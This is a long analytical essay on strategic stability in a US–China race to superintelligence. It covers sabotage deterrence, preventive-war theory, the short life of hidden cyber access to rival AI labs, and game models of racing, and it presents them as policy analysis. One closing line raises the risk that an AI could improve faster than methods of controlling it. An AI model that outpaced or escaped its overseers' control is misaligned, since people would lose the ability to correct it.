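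Hendrycks and Khoja consider this the wrong test for a threat that does not rely on retaliation or attribution. They may be right about deterrence, but their point is weaker when applied to crisis stability. A government with missiles at sea can wait when its information is unclear because it can still retaliate later, whereas one that relies on disrupting a project has to decide before the project succeeds. In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM accepted that poor visibility and doubts about whether sabotage would work make MAIM less stable than its nuclear counterpart, but did not consider these problems pressing while AI labs had terrible security and there were few frontier data centres.

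Hendrycks and Khoja argue that some ambiguity about red lines can be useful. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the US power grid. But a government knows when it is attacking a power grid, while an AI company that improves its models a little every month might cross its rival's line without anyone in charge realising it.

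Sabotage might only slow a project, not stop it. Abecassis says Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises about superintelligence, he has often seen the American and Chinese teams covertly sabotage each other while both projects continued more slowly. He calls this dynamic stable but admits the sample is small.

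Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful without preventing superintelligence, if it slows a bid for dominance or pushes a state towards less risky methods. Their argument is reasonable if both governments can tolerate delay. A government that can't would need to threaten more, and Abecassis expects it to turn to attacks outside the AI sector, with a higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

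### Three cases

A simple example shows how protection changes the two temptations. Suppose that restraint on both sides is worth 0. A successful sprint is worth 100 to the winner and costs the other side 100. Trying to sprint costs 30, and a strike costs the attacker 40, mostly in retaliation. As in the earlier example of the mountain, a strike has a 90% chance of stopping an exposed project and a 30% chance of stopping a protected one. (All these figures are invented.)

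- Striking a known sprint gains 0.9 × 100 − 40 = 50 if the project is exposed, and 0.3 × 100 − 40 = −10 if it is protected.
- Sprinting with an exposed project gains 0.1 × 100 − 30 = −20 if the rival strikes.
- Sprinting gains 100 − 30 = 70 if the rival does not strike.

When **both projects are exposed**, any sprint that the rival notices will lead to a strike, so neither side wants to sprint openly. With no sprint to strike, both sides stay at 0, which is the peace that MAIM is meant to produce.

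The answer depends heavily on what each side can see. With these figures, a secret sprint becomes worthwhile if the chance of a strike in time is below about 78%. The rival should strike on suspicion once it puts the chance of a secret sprint above about 44%. If visibility is poor, both sides can therefore be tempted to sprint and to strike at the same time, and a strike on suspicion may destroy a project whose owner was keeping to the bargain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis even if the fear was unjustified.

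A state with no leading AI project of its own has less to lose from retaliation in kind. IAPS suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it can't compete in other ways. The vulnerability would not be mutual, so deterring Russia would require the threat of some other form of retaliation.

If only one side's project is protected, that side can sprint and gain 70, because its rival would lose 10 by striking. It can also gain 50 by striking if the exposed side sprints. The exposed side can't profit from either sprinting or striking, so it may be tempted to strike before the protection is finished.

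Jervis cites a precedent from 1936, when Germany's foreign minister said that once his country had fortified its western border, the states of Central Europe would see that France could no longer invade Germany and would change their foreign policies. Although the forts were defensive, they would leave Germany freer to act elsewhere.

The exposed side could also turn to heavier weapons. Suppose a missile attack has an 80% chance of stopping the protected project and carries a penalty of 70 for the attacker. The attacker's expected net gain is 10, compared with a net loss of 10 from ordinary sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threatening ballistic attacks alone, which it calls dangerously unstable.

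A state can get much the same protection by threatening retaliation. If an attacker would lose 95 by striking instead of 40, even an exposed project is not worth hitting. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States commits to massive retaliation, hardens its projects and hides its progress. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends milder deterrence through commitments to respond to theft or sabotage with measures such as economic sanctions. If threats like these discourage strikes, they also make it safer to sprint.

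When both projects are protected, neither side gains by striking, so crisis stability is good. Race stability is bad because each side does better by sprinting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither sprinted. A state that sprints alone gains 70, and one that waits while its rival sprints loses 100. If both sprint with equal chances of winning, each can expect to lose 30.

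Some of the RAND critics nevertheless prefer to protect AI projects. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues for making the American AI ecosystem more resilient, drawing on the developments that stabilised the superpowers' nuclear rivalry. Mazarr's alternative also includes hiding, dispersing and hardening AI systems. Protecting a submarine preserves the ability to retaliate, but protecting an AI project also preserves the chance of winning the race, which weakens the nuclear comparison.

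That weakness matters less if there is little to win. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, without giving either side absolute dominance. If the winner of a successful sprint gained only 20 and the loser lost 20, a side would lose 10 by sprinting, even if nobody interfered, and 22 by striking an exposed project. Both sides could then protect their projects without giving either a reason to sprint or strike.

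Leaders might put the harm from losing the race at 200 if they expected it to end their state's independence. A strike on a protected project would then have an expected net gain of 0.3 × 200 − 40 = 20, so they would be tempted to attack despite a 70% chance of failure.

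## Attacking a rival's AI project before it succeeds

A leader who expects his state to lose its independence in the AI race may attack a rival even if the odds of success are poor and the rival has threatened nobody. This seems odd at first, because war destroys lives and wealth, and both sides could usually do better by agreeing beforehand to roughly what the war would have decided. The leading state could offer the other a share of the gains from its AI in exchange for not attacking.

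### Promises a stronger state need not keep

The American political scientist James Fearon explained why such offers can fail in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). A rising state can promise to share, but it cannot bind itself to keep the promise, because no higher authority can enforce it. Once the state is stronger, it can demand better terms. Its rival foresees this and may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. This *commitment problem* can lead to war between governments that are rational, well informed and not especially aggressive.

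*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) focuses on the size and speed of shifts in power. If power shifts far enough and fast enough, the rising state is "certain to want to renege", so the declining state fights while it still has the strength. Powell (2004) had found the same pattern in models of coups and secessionist wars. In each model, two sides repeatedly divide something valuable but cannot commit to future divisions, and the amount each could seize by force changes over time.

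Powell (2006) argues that a prize two states cannot share does not by itself explain a war, because they could draw lots for it. Each could expect as much from the draw as from a war, without the destruction. But the loser could still fight, so the states face a commitment problem. The same argument applies to superintelligence, which people often describe as a prize of this kind.

The American government might promise Beijing access to its best AI models or a say in their military use. China's leaders would have to ask why Washington would keep the promise once it no longer needed their consent. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) look for ways the United States could make such a promise believable.

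### When waiting costs more than war

Suppose two states share a prize worth 1 per year, which could stand for influence, trade or security. Each year counts δ times as much as the one before, so with δ = 0.9, holding the whole prize forever is worth 10. The winner of a war keeps the whole prize forever. One state is declining, and would win with probability p if it fought now and p − Δ if it fought next year or later. Fighting reduces the value it receives by c.

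- Attacking now is worth p/(1 − δ) − c.
- Waiting is worth at most 1 + δ[(p − Δ)/(1 − δ) − c]. The rival can offer the whole prize this year, but from next year it will offer only enough to make war not quite worthwhile.

Attack is unavoidable when the first amount is larger, which rearranges to:

δΔ/(1 − δ) > 1 − p + c(1 − δ)

The left side is what the declining state loses in later years because of the shift. On the right, 1 − p is the most the rival can add to the declining state's share this year, and c(1 − δ) is what the declining state saves by putting off the cost of war.

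With δ = 0.9 and p = 0.5, the condition becomes 9Δ > 0.5 + 0.1c. At c = 2, any shift above about 0.08 satisfies it. A state that expects its chance of victory to drop from 50% to 40% does better to attack at once, because attacking is worth 3 and waiting is worth at most 2.8.

The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. If the chance of victory fell from 50% to 20% in a single year, no offer could prevent the attack. If it fell by three percentage points a year for ten years, each yearly shift would stay below the threshold and the rival could buy peace each year.

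At c = 50, a value closer to nuclear war, the shift would have to exceed 0.61. The declining state can lose at most 0.5, so it should not attack.

High costs rule out an attack even sooner than this suggests. In this model, a peaceful rival can offer the state the whole prize for one year, which is worth 1, and can do no worse afterward than leave it with nothing. Attacking is worth 5 − c, so once c is above 4, attacking is the worse choice however large the shift.

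Nuclear-armed states should then almost never fight preventive wars, unless their leaders think that losing the race would be much worse than getting nothing. Suppose a leader puts the harm of living under a dominant rival at 200 and is certain that it will begin next year. Waiting is worth 1 − 0.9 × 200 = −179. A war with an even chance of victory and a harm of 50 from the fighting is worth 5 − 100 − 50 = −145, so he attacks. Much of the debate about preventive war over AI is about whether any leader would come to hold beliefs like these.

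### Hidden projects and mistaken attacks

Fearon and Powell treated the shift in power as something that happens on its own, like population growth. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro objected in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that most large and rapid shifts result from a government's decision to invest in new weapons. If a rival can see the investment and would go to war over it, the government does better not to invest, and peace lasts. Hendrycks and colleagues reason similarly when they expect the threat of sabotage to discourage a bid for AI dominance.

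Peace is less secure when a government can hide what it is doing, because its rival may attack on suspicion, as in the earlier example of a secret sprint. Debs and Monteiro found that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against countries that are not arming, because a more effective attack is worth making on weaker evidence. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors found no active programme to build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

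Satellites can photograph a rival's data centre but cannot show which model it is training or how well the training is going. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. By Debs and Monteiro's reasoning, a government might start one anyway if it thought the evidence was unlikely to improve before the project succeeded.

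It is also less clear that the government decides whether to invest when private companies lead the work, as they do in the United States. A company that earns money from better models has a reason to keep improving them that is unrelated to dominance. American AI progress therefore falls somewhere between a weapons programme, which a threat might stop, and the economic growth described in the older theory.

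### Do states use their windows?

In 1984 American strategists worried about a "window of vulnerability", a period in which Soviet missiles might be able to destroy American ones in their silos. Richard Ned Lebow argued in an article that year that states often do not exploit such windows, and that a military opening alone is a poor guide to when wars begin.

Germany had an excellent opportunity to attack France in 1905, when defeat by Japan and a revolution at home had crippled France's ally Russia. It did not attack, and it went to war in 1914 in a worse position. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its atomic monopoly either. NSC-68, a 1950 policy paper by President Truman's advisers, considered a preventive attack and rejected it. It argued that many Americans would find such an attack repugnant and that bombing alone would probably not make the Soviet government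 surrender.

These cases don't refute the theory, since the inequality allows for peace when the expected losses from war are large or the shift in power is gradual. But leaders clearly weigh other factors too, and they may not recognize the window for an attack at the time. The political scientist Jack Levy argues that limited shifts in power are most likely to trigger a preventive response when they cross an important military threshold, the clearest example being the acquisition of nuclear weapons. An AI project may never produce an event as unmistakable as a nuclear test, so a worried government could see no obvious moment to act, or could mistake several other moments for the right one.

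The theory is also incomplete about which side attacks. It predicts that a rising state will keep the peace because it gains by waiting. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) observes that Germany and Japan were weak and rising before the Second World War and fought anyway. Japan attacked in 1941 after a US oil cutoff threatened to end its rise.

AI may offer a parallel. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American policy came to rely on chips as the chokepoint for slowing China down. If chip restrictions worked well enough, China might see itself as the declining side, although it has other ways to respond besides attacking, such as making its own chips.

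### Burdette and Demelash's study

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) applied the theory of preventive war to AI in detail. They asked whether developing AGI could tempt states to go to war, either to secure its advantages for themselves or to deny them to a rival. They assumed rapid technical progress and focused on the politics.

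Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables from the later version of the study:

- **The expected shift in power.** The danger is greatest if leaders expect explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if these arrive quickly and the first state to get them keeps its lead.
- **How well different preventive strategies would work.** An attack has to forestall the decline, and a leader who doubts that it would has less reason to order one.
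- **What those strategies would cost.** Dispersed and hardened data centres, with spare capacity elsewhere, would make an attack more expensive.
- **Whether conflict seems inevitable.** This includes the fear that the rival will make intolerable demands once it is stronger, even if it never goes to war.

The first three correspond roughly to Δ, p and c. The fourth concerns the value of peace, which the simple model fixes at whatever the rival would offer.

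The incentive to attack a rival's AI project depends heavily on how quickly AI spreads through an economy and an army. If it spreads slowly, a state that is behind can expect to catch up and has less reason to panic. It also has less reason to panic if, as Stokes argues in a report for CNAS (2026), its rival must still convert AGI into power. He adds that AGI would have to do valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives.

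Burdette and Demelash worked through three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low, but that a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than a war to prevent one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the later version, repeats both conclusions.

The second finding may seem surprising, because most discussion of AI deterrence imagines the state that is behind as the attacker. But the inequality gives some support for it. Suppose AGI gives its owner a 90% chance of winning a war, and the cost is still 2. A shift of only about 0.03 then justifies an attack on a rival that is catching up, because the rival has so little left to offer. A state that is far behind, with a 20% chance of winning, would get 0.2 × 10 − 2 = 0 by attacking, which is less than the leader could offer it for a single year of peace. (These figures are an illustration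 and do not come from the study.)

Uncertainty probably has a similar effect. A state without AGI has to guess what its rival's project will be able to do, while a state that has AGI knows what it would lose by sharing it.

The main historical objection to expecting such an attack is that the American atomic monopoly ended without a war. But that is only one case, and the bomb gave the United States less of an advantage in the 1940s than the first state with AGI would have under Burdette and Demelash's most dangerous assumptions. Even with the bomb, American planners would have had to deal with a huge Soviet army in Europe. A state with AGI might be able to disable a rival's project with cyberattacks and suffer little in return. If so, it would be more tempted to attack than Truman was.

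### Who rates the danger higher

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, contains differing views on how worried to be about the race. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks the way companies and states now develop AI will, by default, probably lead to an international crisis or worse. He fears that a state will feel it has to strike first if it believes a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. He would still let a coalition threaten military action, as a last resort, against states whose AI breaches agreed safety standards and poses a clear and imminent threat. A known rule like this would reduce the guesswork that Debs and Monteiro consider so dangerous, if anyone could verify compliance.

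Fearon, writing in the same volume, is much less worried. He does not think AGI would let a state conquer a rival with well-protected nuclear forces. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Even enormous growth from AGI, he argues, would give a state limited power to coerce China or the United States, so he sees no good reason for a preventive attack. In terms of the inequality, he believes that Δ is smaller than the enthusiasts think and that c is enormous.

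Karl Mueller, another contributor, argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI will matter more than what it can do. A government might attack to stop a capability that would never have worked. In a July 2025 RAND paper, circulated in Argentina as *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, he also argued that uncertainty might make the pressure to attack especially strong, or might discourage leaders from taking a great risk over a danger whose size and timing they cannot judge.

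*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants were asked how the US government should respond to the arrival of an AGI. Those who thought that AGI would give the first mover an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. This is a little evidence for the theory, although participants in an exercise don't have to live with the consequences of their recommendations, such as war.

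The American and Chinese governments may start from different beliefs. According to Transformer, American policy circles adopted the ideas that AGI was imminent, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. An article in American Affairs reports that high-level discussion of AI's potential in China is quite different from the American idea of a sprint to AGI. Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to let American companies build AGI first, expecting to copy it quickly and use it better. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control a private lab's AGI. If so, spying would suit them better than sabotage, since an attack would damage the research they hoped to steal.

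Some of the disagreement is about what counts as an attack. Burdette and Demelash consider war unlikely, while Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage, and both could be right. Mueller notes that if an attack has few downsides, a state has little reason not to try it, even when the chance of success is tiny. A cyberattack that the victim can't trace might have almost none. The danger for stability is that the victim may respond more forcefully. A state also has a reason to attack early if its means of attack will soon stop working.

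### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

States have faced a similar choice when a rival was trying to build nuclear weapons. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a government attacked another state's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that such attacks were more likely if the two states had fought each other before, if the state seeking the bomb was highly autocratic, and if the two had very different foreign policy interests.

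China in the early 1960s met all three conditions for an American attack. It had fought the United States in Korea a decade earlier, Mao's government was a dictatorship, and the two countries were at odds over most of Asia. The Kennedy administration sounded out Moscow about joint action, without success. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later. A State Department study earlier that year had concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the political costs and military risks of an attack. American planners also could not be sure of finding every important site. In effect, they judged Δ in the inequality to be small, and events over the next sixty years have mostly supported that judgment.

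In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad before it had begun operating, and Israel lost no planes. Iraq could no longer use the reactor to make plutonium. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack pushed Iraq to start a determined secret weapons programme, while forcing it onto a slower technical route. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered a large uranium enrichment effort that foreign intelligence services had mostly missed.

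An attack on a large data centre could have a similar result. The victim might lose a year or two, then rebuild in smaller, better hidden sites, and its government might now see the project as a matter of survival.

The simple model greatly overstates the value of delaying a rival's AI project because it assumes that a war stops the project permanently. Suppose the project would reduce a state's share of the prize by 0.3 every year, starting next year, and attacking would reduce the state's payoff by 2. Stopping the project permanently saves 9 × 0.3 = 2.7, which justifies the attack. Delaying it by three years saves only about 0.7. The delay would have to last about 13 years to justify the attack.

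The delay caused by an attack can be hard to measure, as it was in Iran. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined in, attacking Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. An early report from the Pentagon's intelligence agency put the setback at a few months, but the Pentagon later said it was closer to two years. The attacks destroyed equipment, but they also left outsiders knowing much less about what remained. Iran suspended its cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer account for roughly 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, not far below weapons grade.

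Israel and the United States attacked Iran again in early 2026, once more citing its nuclear programme among their reasons. These attacks are harder to assess as prevention because they were part of a wider war, but a second campaign within a year suggests that the first had not removed the fear that motivated it. Iran also retaliated more widely, bombing Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March.

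Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) point out that the usual account explains why a commitment problem starts a war but not how fighting solves it. If the defeated state can rebuild, it will be rising again in a few years, and its promises will be no more believable than before. The attacker then has to choose between accepting the shift in power it fought to prevent, attacking repeatedly, and trying to replace the other government.

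Neither Iraq in 1981 nor Iran in 2025 and 2026 had nuclear weapons to respond with. An American or Chinese leader who ordered an open attack on the other country's AI project would take a much larger risk, and repeating the attack every few years would multiply that risk. Covert sabotage avoids most of it, but is also likely to delay the rival's project the least.

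## Capabilities that must be used before they are lost

Another weakness of covert sabotage is that the means of carrying it out can stop working. A government might spend years getting into a rival's computer networks, then lose access overnight because the rival installed a routine update. A government that expects to lose access may attack while it still can. Strategists call this "use it or lose it" pressure.

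The pressure to use a capability before it is lost differs from the fear of a rising rival because the state's own capability is expiring, even if the rival never grows stronger. The remedies also differ. A state that fears a rising rival wants promises about the future, which are subject to the commitment problem, while a state with an expiring capability might be satisfied with a replacement.

### Missiles in silos

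The idea comes from nuclear strategy, where exposed missiles gave their owner a reason to fire early. The pressure grew in the 1970s, when both superpowers put several warheads on each missile, so that one missile could destroy several enemy missiles in their silos.

In the 1970s, American hawks warned that Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to destroy American missiles in their silos, as von Hippel (2024) recounts in *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers*. The Pentagon planned to shuttle missiles among 5,000 shelters, but Nevada and Utah refused to host them. It settled for being ready to launch its silo-based missiles before the incoming warheads arrived, which would give a president only minutes to decide. A Soviet official's archive later showed that Soviet missiles still weren't accurate enough in 1991, so the Americans had put themselves under this pressure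 because of an overestimate.

*In defense of silo-based ICBMs* (Podvig, 2021) argues that the pressure to launch missiles before they are lost depends on how a state plans to use them. A state that already expects to lose most of its missiles, and plans to retaliate with the rest, has no reason to hurry. The Soviet leadership chose to plan this way in 1969. Only a handful of its 200 or so heavy missiles might survive an attack, but with ten warheads each, a handful could be enough to retaliate.

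Von Hippel quotes General George Lee Butler, the first head of US Strategic Command, on a requirement for American planners to destroy 80% of the adversary's nuclear forces. The planners realised that they could not guarantee this if the president waited out an attack, so they built procedures that pushed him towards launching early.

A state that wants to stop a rival's AI project is closer to the American position than the Soviet one, because its sabotage has to work before the project succeeds. Any sabotage capability it still has after that may be useless.

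### Hidden access to a rival's systems

Suppose a state has a secret way into the network of a rival's AI lab, and each month there is a 10% chance that the rival finds and closes it. The chance that it still works after a year is 0.9¹², or about 28%.

Whether to wait depends on how much more the access would be worth later. Let d be the monthly chance of losing it and c the monthly chance that a serious crisis begins. If the state can use the access only once, saving it for a crisis is better than using it today when:

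value in a crisis / value today > [1 − (1 − d)(1 − c)] / [(1 − d)c]

If c is 2%, the results are as follows.

| Monthly chance of loss | Chance of surviving a year | Waiting pays if use in a crisis is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 1.5 times use today |
| 5% | 54% | 3.6 times |
| 10% | 28% | 6.6 times |
| 20% | 7% | 13.5 times |

Waiting can also be worthwhile if the value of an attack rises steadily, as it might while a rival's training run nears completion. If the chance of losing the capability is 10% a month, the attack's value must grow by more than about 11% a month to justify waiting another month.

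If retaliation would harm a state more than sabotage today would benefit it, the state does better to let its access to the target lapse, however quickly that access is expiring.

*Timing of cyber conflict* (2014), by Robert Axelrod and Rumen Iliev of the University of Michigan, added the possibility of using a means of attack more than once. In its model, "persistence" is the chance that a means of attack survives the year if nobody uses it, and "stealth" is the chance that it survives being used. Each year, the stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6. In the main example, using the means of attack halves its chance of survival, and a gain next year is worth 90% of the same gain now.

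The state should attack at once, even at the lowest stakes, if persistence is 20% or 30%, but wait for stakes of 3 or higher if it is 90%. The stakes of international crises are less evenly spread than dice rolls, however, because a few crises matter far more than the rest. If the six possible stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, then by the same formula a state with 90% persistence should hold out for 16 or 32, while one with 28% persistence should pass up only the lowest stakes.

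High stealth, unlike high persistence, encourages a state to use a capability early, because the state loses little by using something it can probably use again. This helps explain why governments spy on each other's networks all the time but rarely sabotage them.

Axelrod and Iliev think the Stuxnet attack on Iran fits their model. The worm probably had low persistence because it relied on four flaws unknown to the software's makers, its designers hid it well, and the stakes were high. They also describe a case of using a weapon too early. In 2010 China, which controlled 97% of the world's rare-earth exports, stopped exporting them to Japan after the Japanese detained a fishing captain. Japan released him within three days, but importing countries then invested in other suppliers, and China could not use the same threat again.

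The model covers only the attacker's choice. In a real confrontation, the rival would also think about the deadline. If it announced a security overhaul for March, it would have to worry about an attack before then.

### The laggard's last chance to interfere

A state with several ways into a rival's systems can usually lose some of them and still get in. If it has ten, and each independently has a 28% chance of lasting the year, the chance that at least one still works at the end of it is about 96%.

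The state that is behind in AI has a different worry, that the leader's AI will become good enough to search all of the leader's networks and close all ten at once. The laggard's chance of keeping at least one could then be 28% instead of 96%. Wildeford and Delaney list better cyber defence among the likely benefits of getting superintelligence first. A laggard that expects this has a reason to attack while the leader's defences are still ordinary, although the leader's project may also look less threatening then.

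The strength of this pressure depends on what other capabilities the laggard has. If its missiles could still reach the leader's data centres, it would keep some ability to interfere, but using them would carry a much greater risk of war.

### The leader's temporary advantage

The leader can also lose its AI advantage if rivals attack the project, steal its results or catch up. Catching up is the familiar problem of a closing window of opportunity, but an attack would deprive the leader of the AI capability itself.

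Even a lead of a few months might look worth exploiting. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, argued that if AI research sped up enough, a small gap in time could become a large gap in ability. The commenter also called stealing a rival's AI arguably a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap. A leader who expected theft or an attack would have less time to make the advantage last.

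But a government can use an advantage without attacking anyone. In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model to about 50 partner organisations so that they could repair important software before other companies had anything comparable. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), a late-May update on the effort, Anthropic said it expected many developers to have equally capable models soon. A government with a short lead could likewise use it to strengthen its own defences, which would remain useful after the lead ended. The government would then be under less pressure to attack while it was ahead, but any rival with hidden access to its systems would be under more pressure to use that access before losing it.

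### Does AI make hidden access expire sooner?

Software flaws used to stay hidden for a long time. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied more than 200 exploits for flaws that had no public fix. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, though about a quarter did not last eighteen months. Outsiders found and disclosed only about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile within a year.

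These figures come from one group's collection, which may not be typical. Brown of Exodus, a company in the business, put the average life closer to one year, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. At a constant rate of loss, an average life of 6.9 years means losing about 1% a month, and one of one year means losing about 8%.

The difference is much larger for an operation that needs several flaws at once. If it needs four, and each is lost independently, the chance that all four survive a year is about 79% at the 5.7% rate of discovery, but only about 2% if the average flaw lasts a year.

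AI has greatly sped up the search for software flaws. Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks of their project. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older model two versions earlier.

It is uncertain how much of this is due to the new model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. Across 21 organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but spending on finding them had surged too. The model found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program that people had already checked very thoroughly. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws.

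A state's hidden access is at risk whether flaws are found because of the model's ability or the money spent on the search. Axelrod and Iliev predicted in 2014 that more effort spent on finding flaws would make unused capabilities less likely to keep working and lead attackers to use them sooner.

A flaw remains usable until someone fixes it, however, and repair has been slow. By late May, programmers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Anthropic expected many more fixes within the usual 90 days, but after five months only 202 of the project's 26,153 findings had been fixed and only about a tenth had reached Anthropic's public disclosure ledger, according to VulnCheck's *Anthropic Glasswing Receipts*.

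Companies repair their own code faster. Business customers used another Anthropic model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. AI labs have good models and strong reasons to use them on their own systems, so hidden access to a lab may now expire much sooner than access to the utilities that supply it. Tierney, Wilson and colleagues found in *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons* that minor updates came every 20 days on average for mobile phones but every 178 days for industrial control systems, which run power and cooling equipment. A state that could no longer quietly spoil a training run but could still get into the power supply would be left with the more visible and provocative form of sabotage.

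The essay *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, by a co-author of Epoch AI's review, expects defenders to win eventually by finding almost every flaw before attackers do. It guesses that Mythos Preview and earlier tools have already found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code they examined. If the flaws a state keeps secret were typical of severe flaws in such code, one such search followed by prompt repairs would eliminate about as much of its stock as losing 10% a month for a year.

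The same essay predicts a rough transition in 2026 and 2027. Attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw and exploit it against anyone who has not installed the fix. For a while this gives attackers many short-lived openings, the kind they have most reason to use immediately.

It is not clear that the searches have found many flaws that governments were saving. The Cipher Brief's *Anthropic Mythos* (2026), an opinion piece, asserts that some were tools states had built over decades, but gives no evidence. The flaws states value most might also be unusual ones that AI tends to miss.

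Attackers can use AI to replace capabilities they lose. Epoch AI found clearer progress in turning known flaws into working attacks, where Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. The CyberWire relays an Axios report that the US National Security Agency is using the model. A state that can find new ways into a target's systems every month has little reason to worry about losing an old one, so the pressure to use access before losing it should be greatest on states that face AI-assisted defenders but lack comparable AI.

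### Reasons to hold an option in reserve

Using hidden access to sabotage a rival's AI project usually destroys that access. The attacker loses the chance to use it again and may also lose its best source of information about the project. A government that sabotaged a training run could be unable to tell, when it most needed to know, whether the project had recovered.

States do hold back capabilities that they could lose by waiting. In 2024, American agencies reported that Chinese hackers had kept access to some US infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently without disrupting them. China denied involvement. Some military planners treat such access as a stock that needs regular replacement. Tierney and colleagues estimated that the US Marine Corps would need to spend $125 million to $375 million over five years to keep at least five cyber weapons working. *A Matter of Time*,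 by Smeets, suggests that the short life of cyberweapons may explain why states have deployed them less than spying tools.

This record comes mostly from peacetime, when the gain from an attack was modest and better opportunities might come later. It may be a poor guide to what a government would do if it believed its rival was months from superintelligence and about to shut intruders out of every network. Hidden access to a rival's networks also does little to deter the rival while it stays hidden, whereas a missile can deter without being fired. A government that reveals the access as a warning invites the rival to close it.

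Even so, losing access over several months is less urgent than having minutes to decide whether to launch missiles. Leaders have time to check their information, look for another way in or negotiate. Some attacks are also reversible. Von Hippel points out that a president can launch bombers on a warning because, unlike missiles, they can turn back. A state might similarly interrupt a rival's training run without destroying anything, then stop once talks began. But the rival would then know about the intrusion and could shut the attacker out, so the attacker would have given up its access for a short delay. A leader might also order an interruption on weaker evidence, because it seems less drastic than destroying a data centre.

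## Does the threat of sabotage discourage a sprint?

A leader considering a sprint has to take into account whether a rival will interrupt it. But states would have reasons to race or to hold back even if sabotage were impossible, and how much a threat of sabotage matters depends on those reasons.

### Two versions of the race

People who want the United States to race often have a *prisoner's dilemma* in mind. In this game each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. *Against racing to AGI* sets out the view, before criticising it, with these payoffs (A's comes first in each cell):

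| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each instead of the 3 each they would get if both held back.

In a *coordination game* the best choice depends on what the other player does, so there is more than one stable outcome. A *trust dilemma* is a coordination game in which both players prefer mutual restraint, but each will defect if it expects the other to. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence would be a game of this kind:

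| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The paper's printed table swaps the 0 and the 2, which contradicts its text. If B holds back, A now does worse by 8 if it races than if it holds back too. If B races, A still does slightly better by racing. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that B will do the same.

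People who favour a race usually believe that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman start from these beliefs and conclude that winning would be worth much less than it seems. Rivals who feared for their survival might attack the project, the AI would have to improve so fast that methods of controlling it could hardly keep up, and the few people in charge of it might become strong enough to overthrow their own government.

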